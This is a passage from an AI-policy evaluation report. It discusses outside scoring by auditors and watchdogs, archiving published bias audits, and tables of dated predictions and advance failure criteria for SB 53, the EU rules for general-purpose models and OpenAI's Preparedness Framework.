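Outsiders, including New York's state auditors and the Midas Project, found many of the problems in these cases. Forlini reported the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed SB 53 about a year after Newsom signed it, early enough for officials to act on their findings.

Outside scoring depends on records that nobody can quietly change. When Gerchick and colleagues collected New York's bias audits, they found that employers or auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so they began saving permanent copies and built a public tracker. They still lost one report, which disappeared from its website before they had saved it properly. A central public archive would have made their work much easier, and legislators could require one in any law that relies on published documents.

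A clear standard of success also helps. Wang and colleagues recommend that a company's commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They suggest that the company report publicly on its progress within six months. The White House adopted some of these recommendations in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse.

Scores can still miss whether a law is enforced or achieves results. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) ties each score to a particular provision and records the cutoff date and any missing evidence, so that others can check the work. But it assesses what governments provide on paper and doesn't estimate enforcement or results. New York City's hiring law would have looked much better on paper in 2021 than it did in practice two years later.

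| Method | Who uses it | Main weakness so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions with probabilities | Coefficient Giving, GiveWell, forecasting tournaments | Few concern what an AI policy will achieve |
| Criteria for failure, set in advance | Almost nobody among the advocates in these cases | Supporters can reinterpret a bad result |
| Outside scoring | State auditors, watchdogs, academic researchers | It usually starts late and relies on public documents |

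The largest gap is the lack of criteria for failure. Anthropic had not said what would count as failure before it graded its 2023 theory of change, so it was free to call the race to the top largely successful. Advocates could set such criteria now for measures whose results are still unknown.

| Measure | Prediction that needs a probability | Result that should count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's incident reports | California's 2027 and 2028 summaries will include at least one loss of control | The summaries include none, although companies have disclosed such incidents themselves |
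| EU rules for general-purpose models | The Commission will open a formal investigation of a frontier developer by June 2027 | By August 2028 the Commission has documented a serious breach but has not ordered a change or imposed a fine |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The next version will still require a pause at the Critical level | OpenAI removes the requirement, or a model reaches the level and OpenAI ignores it |

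A wrong prediction could reveal a mistake within a year or two, while there is still time to amend the law or redirect the funding. Funders are best placed to make this routine by asking for a short list of such predictions and failure criteria with every AI policy grant.
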